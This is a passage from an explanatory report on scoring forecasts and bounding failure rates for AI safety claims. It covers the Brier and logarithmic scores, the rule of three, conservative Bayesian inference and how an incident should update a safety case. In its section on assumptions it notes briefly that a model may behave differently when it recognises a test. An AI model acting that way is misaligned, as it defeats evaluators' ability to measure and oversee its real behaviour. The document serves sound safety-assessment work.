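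*Radar Maxima* (2025), which evaluates forecasts of heavy rain at 399 weather stations, still adopts this principle and measures sharpness by how much the forecasts vary. Forecasts issued at midday became less sharp as the lead time increased. Honest forecasts about AI should do the same. An evaluator who has just tested a model may have good reason to depart from the base rate when forecasting next month's incidents, but has less reason to do so for a model that nobody has built yet.

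### How the scores treat small probabilities

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −log(*p*) if the event happens, or −log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Lower is better, and this score is also proper. The figures below use natural logarithms.

| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Logarithmic score, no event | Logarithmic score, event |
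|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If the event happens, the forecaster who said 0.1% has a Brier score only 2% worse than the one who said 1%, but a logarithmic score 50% worse. Serafini and colleagues explain that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between forecasts and the logarithmic score on relative ones. These two forecasts are less than one percentage point apart, but one is ten times the other.

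The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule. When the event happens, the scores of the 1% and 0.1% forecasts differ by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, because the first forecast gave the event ten times the probability. When nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is only 1.009 in favor of the 0.1% forecast and the scores differ by 0.009, so it takes about 254 uneventful cases to offset one event.

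This connection also explains why a forecaster can't recover from a forecast of exactly zero if the event happens. Zero means the event is impossible, so the likelihood ratio against the forecast is infinite, and no number of later successes can bring the average log score back down. The Brier score for the same mistake is 1, barely more than the 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1%.

The contrast between the Brier and logarithmic scores persists over a long record. Over 10,000 runs with 10 incidents, a rate of 0.1%, the total Brier score is 10.80 for a forecaster who always said 1%, 9.99 for one who always said 0.1%, and 10.00 for one who always said zero. The forecaster who ruled out incidents therefore scores only 0.01 points worse than the one who gave the correct rate. The three forecasters' total logarithmic scores, in the same order, are 146.5, 79.1 and infinity.

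### The case for each score

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In one example, an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and one forecaster says zero while another says 1 in 400. Jewson considers zero a failure and 1 in 400 a reasonably good attempt, but zero gets the better Brier score. Serafini and colleagues give the general rule that, for any event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also favours the logarithmic score for rare events, because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

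The main argument for the Brier score is that no single case can dominate it. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave an incident a probability of 1 in 10 million receives a penalty of 16.1 if it happens, about as much as a forecaster who says 1% each time accumulates over 1,600 uneventful runs. If observers then disagree about whether the incident met the definition, the ranking of forecasters could depend on who is right.

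Infinite scores are also awkward in practice, and researchers have avoided them by replacing forecasts of zero with 0.0001, as Casati, Wilson and colleagues (2008) describe in a review also titled *Forecast verification*. The replacement value is arbitrary, and a forecaster who knows it in advance can exploit it. In the record of 10,000 runs above, a replacement of 0.0001 would give the forecaster who always said zero a total of 93.1, much better than the 146.5 for always saying 1%. With a replacement of 1 in 10 million, the total would be 161.2, which is worse than 146.5.

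*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that the Brier score treats equal-sized overestimates and underestimates alike. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as when officials raise an alarm only above a certain probability, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. By that test, the logarithmic score suits claims about severe AI harms, with a rule against stating a probability of exactly zero. For misbehaviour that occurs in several per cent of runs, the Brier score works well and its three parts are easy to interpret.

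Neither score can make up for a lack of events. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cases, using confidence intervals to decide when the difference in scores was large enough to prefer one forecast. Under both scores, they could prefer the higher forecast only after more than 12 events and the lower one only after fewer than 2. Even if 0.1% is correct, the chance of more than 12 events is only about one in five.

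### Reliability diagrams when events are rare

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–5% and 5–15%, and draws a point for each bin. Perfectly reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. A point below it means the forecast probabilities were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. A flat line of points indicates little resolution.

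If serious incidents are rare, nearly every forecast falls in the diagram's lowest bin, which groups 0.01% with 4%. Dividing that bin into smaller ones doesn't help much, because most of them contain thousands of forecasts but no incidents. The table shows an invented record of 18,000 runs with three incidents. The last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval, which would be the error bar on the diagram.

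| Forecast | Runs | Incidents expected | Incidents observed | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.074% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.021% to 0.29% |

The points for the two lowest forecasts lie at zero, and would probably lie there whether those forecasts were exactly right or several times too high. The point for 0.1% lies on the diagonal, but its error bar runs from about a fifth of the forecast to almost three times the forecast. The three incidents would also have been consistent with a forecast of 0.03% or 0.25% for those runs. One more incident would have moved the point from 0.1% to 0.13%.

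Small bins can also make good forecasts look bad. Suppose the evaluator had split the 3,000 runs into ten bins of 300, with forecasts all close to 0.1%. The observed frequency in a bin of 300 can be 0% or 0.33% but nothing in between, so every point would miss the diagonal even if the forecasts were perfect. Casati and colleagues report that small bins tend to inflate the reliability term of the Brier score for this reason.

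Seasonal forecasters have a similar shortage of data. Mason notes that few have records longer than about two decades, and that they can usually draw a meaningful reliability diagram only by pooling forecasts over large areas. AI evaluators can pool forecasts too, but they risk mixing unlike cases. They can also forecast more common kinds of misbehaviour, as OpenAI has done in predictions it later scored.

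### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to take an interest in forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that judging forecasters only on those occasions favours the ones who always predict disaster.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and a random part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, and the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew the predictable part but added a large constant to every forecast. The table gives their average scores, where lower is better, on all outcomes and on roughly the highest 5%.

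| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% | Logarithmic score, all outcomes | Logarithmic score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. A proper score doesn't prevent this, because it stops being proper once someone selects or weights cases by outcome. If a disaster counts 100 times as much as an uneventful case, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by saying 50%. If only disasters count, the best forecast is always 100%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive this gives forecasters to exaggerate, since nobody checks their forecasts when the extreme event doesn't occur.

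The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the random part of the outcomes small, the perfect forecaster ranked first even when judged only on extreme outcomes. Serious AI incidents are probably still hard to predict, because evaluators have seen so few of them.

An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public, and a higher court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near the city in the preceding days was about 0.1%. The earthquake alone could not show that this estimate was wrong. Checking it would require looking at many occasions when the estimate was 0.1% and counting how often an earthquake followed.

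The same thing can happen after an AI incident. Suppose two of 200 model releases lead to a serious incident. An evaluator had given each release a 1% chance of causing one, and a commentator had given each 90%. On the two releases that led to incidents, the commentator's average Brier score is 0.01 and the evaluator's is 0.98. Reporters will probably call the commentator far-sighted and ask the evaluator to explain the mistake. Over all 200 releases, however, the evaluator scores 0.0099 and the commentator 0.80.

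Developers can make the opposite error by citing only the releases that went well. On those 198 releases, someone who put every risk at zero would have a perfect score.

An incident should still count against a low forecast, and engineers can learn a lot from a single failure about why a safeguard didn't work. But to judge the forecaster, Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. For AI, that means collecting every release that an evaluator gave a 1% chance of an incident, including the uneventful ones, and checking whether about 1% of them led to one. This is possible only if evaluators record their forecasts before release and publish all of them.

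Someone who cares mainly about extreme outcomes can use a weighted score that remains proper but gives more weight to part of the range of possible outcomes, such as rainfall above a certain amount. With such scores, the perfect forecaster ranked first again in the simulation. But they were often no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at detecting which of two forecasters was right. Lerch and colleagues attribute this to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theorem that the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses is the one based on their likelihood ratio. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio, provided the total includes every case.

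## What a record without incidents shows

Most AI models have never caused a serious incident, so their failure rate can't be estimated by counting incidents. A clean record is still evidence against a high rate, because a model that failed often would probably have failed by now. This evidence gets stronger with the number of clean trials, meaning runs, conversations or tasks that ended without a failure.

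### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

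*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The 95% means that if the true rate were at the bound or higher, a record this long would have no incidents at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

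In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the rule of three to about 100,000 public conversations that they re-ran with OpenAI's models. They note that a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. A misbehaviour that never appeared could therefore still occur about 300 times in 10 million conversations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use the same rule for side effects that no patient had in a trial.

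The bound can be far above any plausible estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one had such a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The new agent might be safer or much more dangerous, and doctors would need about 2,000 patients with no serious reactions to bring the bound down to the old rate.

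The number 3 limits only the average number of failures in the next *n* trials, and bad luck can push the actual count higher. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) correct the mistake of treating 3 as a limit on the actual count and suggest a "rule of four" for future counts.

A developer who plans to prove a claim with a clean record needs a system whose true failure rate is far below the claimed one. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 1 in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million tasks without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 58 million. A test that allows one failure takes longer, but a system with a true rate below the claimed one is more likely to pass it. Completing 4.7 million tasks with one failure supports the same claim as completing 3 million with none.

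### Telling two rates apart

Often the question is which of two rates is right, such as a developer's figure or a sceptic's. After *n* clean trials, the likelihood ratio in favour of a lower rate *a* over a higher rate *b* is:

((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))ⁿ

For small rates, this reaches 20 to 1 after about 3 / (*b* − *a*) clean trials.

| Lower rate | Higher rate | Clean trials needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
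| 0.1% | 1% | 331 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 3.3 million |

The rule of three is the special case in which the lower rate is zero. If a reader starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely, a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower rate would make them 95% confident in it.

A clean record always favours the lower of two failure rates, so it cannot rule out a rate for being too low. It also provides little evidence for choosing between two rates if both would probably have produced no failures. For example, 33,000 clean trials favour a rate of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10,000 by 20 to 1, but they favour 1 in a million over 1 in 100,000 by only 1.3 to 1.

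### Choosing a prior when nothing has happened

To turn a clean record into a probability for the next trial, an analyst needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the trials. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. It works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next one fails is:

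*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the calculation often use a "noninformative" prior. The uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) treats all failure rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = 0.5) gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Winkler and colleagues also try an informative prior for the contrast agent. Its average equals the old agent's risk, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times the old agent's. The table shows the results of using each of the three priors with the same 167 patients.

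| Prior | Chance that the next patient reacts | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Informative | 0.022% | 0.11% |

A longer clean record doesn't close the relative gap between estimates from the uniform and Jeffreys priors, although more data usually makes the choice of prior less important. After 100,000 clean conversations, the uniform prior gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the Jeffreys prior gives half that. The upper bounds are 3.0 and 1.9 in 100,000. The gap persists because the priors differ most about very low rates, and only those rates are still plausible. Before any trials, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 100,000 under the uniform prior and about 1 in 500 under the Jeffreys prior.

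Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, partly because it is one of only two common noninformative priors that agree with the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues think none of these priors is suitable. Each puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a new contrast agent or an AI model a company was ready to release. They recommend using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty, even though this makes the result openly depend on someone's judgement.

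They also warn that a cautious estimate of an error rate can lead to the wrong kind of caution in the conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was less than 2% using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. She did have the disorder, and the "conservative" bound had made it look less likely. Similarly, if an AI monitor has never raised a false alarm, a reviewer who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate could be too quick to dismiss its first alarm.

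### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers have a method for assessors who can defend one statement about a failure rate but not a whole prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. One case that motivated their work was Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act), but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. The regulators accepted a weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 after a review found that this would be sufficient, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system.

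Some engineers reasoned that if they were fairly sure of a strong claim, they could treat a weaker one as certain. Assessors can test this reasoning with conservative Bayesian inference. They state how confident they are that the failure rate is no higher than some value *y*, then use the most pessimistic prior distribution consistent with that confidence.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an AI agent fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 runs. Before any trials, the worst case consistent with that statement is that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the claim is true, and that the agent always fails if the claim is false. The chance that the next run fails is then:

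0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10009

Nearly all of this comes from the 10% doubt. To get the worst case down to 1 in 1,000 without any trials, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident in the claim.

A single clean run rules out an agent that always fails, so the assessor has to look for a new worst case. A very high failure rate would make the clean record almost impossible, while a rate only just above 1 in 10,000 would add little danger. The worst rate is somewhere in between. If *x* is the doubt and *z* is the failure rate when the claim is false, the assessor chooses the *z* that maximises:

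[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*]

This is the chance of failure on the next run after Bayes' rule has taken account of *n* clean ones. For 1,000 clean runs, the worst value of *z* is about 1 in 880, and the calculation goes as follows:

- An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 90.5% chance of completing 1,000 clean runs. An agent with a rate of 1 in 880 has a 32% chance.
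- By Bayes' rule, the doubt about the claim falls from 10% to 3.8%.
- The chance that the next run fails is 0.962 × 0.0001 + 0.038 × 0.00114, or about 1.4 in 10,000.

The table compares these worst-case results with those from the uniform prior.

| Clean runs | Worst case, starting from 90% confidence (failures per 10,000 runs) | Uniform prior (failures per 10,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 5,000 |
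| 1 | 264 | 3,333 |
| 10 | 38 | 833 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the method to argue that official safety claims are a poor guide to a new system's risk. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that an aircraft has at most a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and certain that the chance is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The worst-case risk on the first flight is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Changing the claim to 1 in a trillion would make almost no difference unless the engineers were also more than 99% confident in it. For a newly released AI model, the chance that the safety argument is wrong will likewise often matter more than the claimed risk.

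### What the method assumes

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This conclusion, like the rule of three and the results above, holds only if the tests resemble real use and whoever checks the results notices every failure. AI evaluators can't assume either condition, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test and some incidents may go undetected. The system must also stay the same, so a retrained model needs new evidence.

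The calculations also treat the trials as independent. A thousand runs of nearly the same task provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the results. An assessor can allow for this by including doubt about independence in the calculation, an approach that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops.

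The assessor's initial confidence must also come from evidence other than the clean runs. If a developer is 90% confident in a model because it has completed 1,000 clean runs, using the same runs to update that confidence counts them twice.

### Too pessimistic or too generous

The method can be too pessimistic, as its inventors accept. In the table, the worst-case result never falls below 1 in 10,000, however long the clean record. The assessor didn't say how far below that the rate might be, so the method assumes it is no lower. Most experts would conclude that a system with millions of clean runs had a lower rate than that. The assessor could add a second statement, such as a 20% chance that the rate is below 1 in a million, but people are poor at judging such extreme probabilities.

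Another remedy is to give some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work through a case in which an expert is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure is 5.4 in 10,000. If the expert also believes the system has a 50% chance of being faultless, the worst-case chance drops to 1.9 in 10,000. This belief might be reasonable for a simple program that engineers have mathematically checked for correctness, but it would be much harder to defend for a large language model.

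The method can also be too optimistic, because its answer depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst case in the table is about a seventh of the uniform prior's figure because the assessor already believed the claim. An assessor who started with 50% confidence instead of 90% would get 3.8 in 10,000 rather than 1.4. If people are overconfident in safety arguments about AI, a method that starts from their confidence will underestimate the risk.

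Assessors can also go wrong by using the worst case for one question to answer another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the resulting errors are always optimistic. In the example of 1,000 clean runs, the assessor's confidence in the claim appeared to rise from 90% to 96.2%. That figure assumes a failure rate of 1 in 880 if the claim is false, which is the worst case for predicting the next run. The worst case for confidence in the claim itself is a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000. A clean record is almost as likely at that rate as at exactly 1 in 10,000, so the lowest justified confidence is still 90%.

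### The limits of testing

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that society expects of its most critical systems. In civil aviation, for example, catastrophic failures had to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. They considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

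Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults early. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They showed that for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An observer who wanted a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore first have to watch the system run that long without failing.

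Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only by supplying confidence that the test would otherwise have to provide. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who saw a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concluded that it had a 50% chance of lasting a million more. In one version of the calculation, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

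A record without incidents can support some AI safety claims but not others. A company that runs hundreds of millions of tasks a year can collect the 3 million tasks without a failure needed to support a failure rate of 1 in a million, if it can detect the failures. But the sample safety objective from Buhl and colleagues is a less than 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophe per year, and supporting that would take 30 million years of deployment without a catastrophe.

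Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than normal. If a system receives one input a month in real use and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover the required number of inputs in 16 days. Testers may be able to check for some AI harms this way, such as an agent deleting files during a short task. It is much harder to speed up tests for a harm that develops over months of interaction between models, staff and outside institutions.

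In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone could establish. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important to know whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software checking the results could be trusted.

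### Evidence beyond the clean record

The main reply to the 1993 papers is that engineers never rely on testing alone. They also use evidence about how the system was built, how it works and what would happen if it failed.

One source of evidence is the developer's previous work, since a method that has produced safe systems before may do so again. But there is usually little of this evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone with no prior knowledge, *n* successes in *n* attempts give a probability of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. A developer that had made five safe models would have a 6 in 7 chance of making a safe sixth, assuming that the new model is similar to the old ones and that all five really were safe.

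Aviation has a much longer record. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that its systems met their safety requirements. Accidents have come from mistakes in the requirements, as in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. This is good evidence that careful engineering can achieve a level of safety that testing cannot demonstrate. However, engineers can check an aircraft's software because they understand how it works in every relevant circumstance, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

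Mathematical proof is another source of evidence. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler call for formal proof in life-critical systems, but say it is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it. A proof also applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For AI, proving properties of the simpler software around a model, such as a program that blocks access to certain files, is more realistic than proving that the model will never try to misuse those files.

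That approach also lowers the reliability the model needs. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. If a model attempts a dangerous action in one of every 10,000 runs, and an independent safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 such actions, the model would cause harm in only 1 in 10 million runs. Testers could check each of the two component rates with tens of thousands of trials at most. As with paired monitors, independence is hard to establish. In experiments, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

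A developer can also limit the damage early failures could do. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) formalises the common practice of operating a new system on a small scale and expanding as the clean record grows. An AI company could let an agent work on isolated projects before giving it access to critical systems. This keeps the number of risky runs small while the uncertainty is greatest, though it cannot prove an extremely low failure rate in advance. The earlier runs are useful evidence for the next stage only if the agent's tasks and opportunities to do harm remain similar.

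## How far one incident should move a claim

One incident can refute a low estimate of a failure rate while leaving the true rate almost unknown. If exactly one of *n* independent trials fails, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.025/*n* to 5.6/*n*, so the upper end is about 220 times the lower. One failure in 1,000 runs is consistent with a rate anywhere from 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 180.

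The lower end of the interval gives a quick test of a claim. If the claimed rate implies fewer than about 0.025 failures over the whole exposure, a single failure puts that rate outside the interval.

As the logarithmic scores showed, one incident multiplies the odds of a 1% incident rate over a 0.1% rate by ten, which offsets about 254 clean runs. If the incident happens on the first run, the evidence favours the 1% rate by 10 to 1, but if it happens after 1,000 clean runs, the evidence still favours the 0.1% rate by about 850 to 1.

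The estimated risk for the next run usually moves less than this. With the uniform prior, one failure in 1,000 runs doubles the estimate from about 0.1% to 0.2%. With the Jeffreys prior, it triples from about 0.05% to 0.15%.

These calculations treat the failure rate as the only unknown. But developers derive most very low estimates of that rate from an argument about why the system is safe, and an incident may mean the argument is wrong.

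### Doubt about the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

As in the earlier aircraft example, doubt about an argument can outweigh the very low risk it estimates. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Counting both possibilities, the total risk is just over one in a million.

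Flaws can lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues also examined a particle collider safety paper that put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. Two researchers found a gap in it after the collider had been running for five years.

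The same reasoning shows how an incident should affect an AI safety claim. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a developer's argument that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious incident per year. If the argument fails, the reader thinks the chance is 1 in 10. Next year's risk is then:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01009

This is about 1%, or a hundred times the claimed figure.

A year without an incident is 99.99% likely if the argument is sound and 90% likely if it isn't. Such a year therefore raises the odds that the argument is sound from 9:1 to about 10:1. The reader's confidence in the argument is then 90.9%, and the estimated risk for next year is 0.92%.

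An incident is 1,000 times as probable if the safety argument fails as if it holds, so one incident changes the odds that it holds from 9:1 to 9:1,000. Confidence in the argument falls from 90% to 0.9%, and the estimated risk of an incident next year rises to 9.9%. The reader would need about 66 consecutive years without an incident to return to 90% confidence.

The table varies one input at a time.

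| Confidence before | Claimed annual rate | Annual rate if the argument fails | Risk before | Confidence after an incident | Risk after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.11% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.02% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1.0% | 0.009% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 8.3% | 0.92% |
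| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 47% | 0.06% |

Even if the claim were a hundred times stronger, the risk would still be 1% before an incident and about 10% after one. Greater initial confidence in the claim lowers the risk before an incident, but lowers it much less after one. The risk after an incident depends mainly on how often incidents would happen if the safety argument were wrong, which developers seldom state.

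A reader may be unsure of that rate too. Suppose the 10% doubt is split equally between rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The risk before an incident is about 0.5%. After an incident, it rises to 9.7%, because an incident is far more likely at the 1 in 10 rate and so almost all the weight shifts to that rate.

One objection is that an unsound argument could just as easily overstate a risk as understate it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when a claimed probability is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that some doubt always remains, so no safety argument could be good enough. They reply that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is wrong.

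The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the rate if the argument fails. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper that compares AI with the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, responds that the Shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decisions about risk often have to rest on rough expert estimates. This justifies using an estimate, but the estimate is still imprecise. In the table, changing this rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the risk after an incident from 9.9% to 0.06%. Developers and their critics should therefore state their estimates of the rate before an incident, when neither side knows which value will favor it.

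### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case combines many smaller claims, each open to doubt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how to measure confidence in the whole case. They distinguish confidence in a claim from any probability stated in the claim. A developer could have low confidence in its argument that there is no risk, but more confidence in its argument that the risk is below some figure.

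One paper applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, to part of an argument about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. Seven parts of the argument had to hold, including the assumptions that link the evidence to the conclusion.

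Barrett and colleagues tried two ways to combine confidence in the parts of a claim into an overall figure. One multiplies the confidence in each part, assuming the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound on overall confidence. Under either method, each part needs about 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall. With lower confidence in the parts, including 60% for one-day detection, the first method gave 20% and the second gave zero.

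Both methods can penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim adds doubt. Multiplying also ignores shared causes of failure. The same team and budget may support detection, revision and withdrawal, so all three could fail together.

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved objection leaves a claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. An incident can be such an objection. If detecting an attack took 11 days, for example, the one-day claim would be false and the seven-day claim would lose its support. A developer can see from this where to start repairs, but not how probable harm now is.

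Herd and Heinemann (2026) propose a way to update confidence during operation in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They describe confidence using belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

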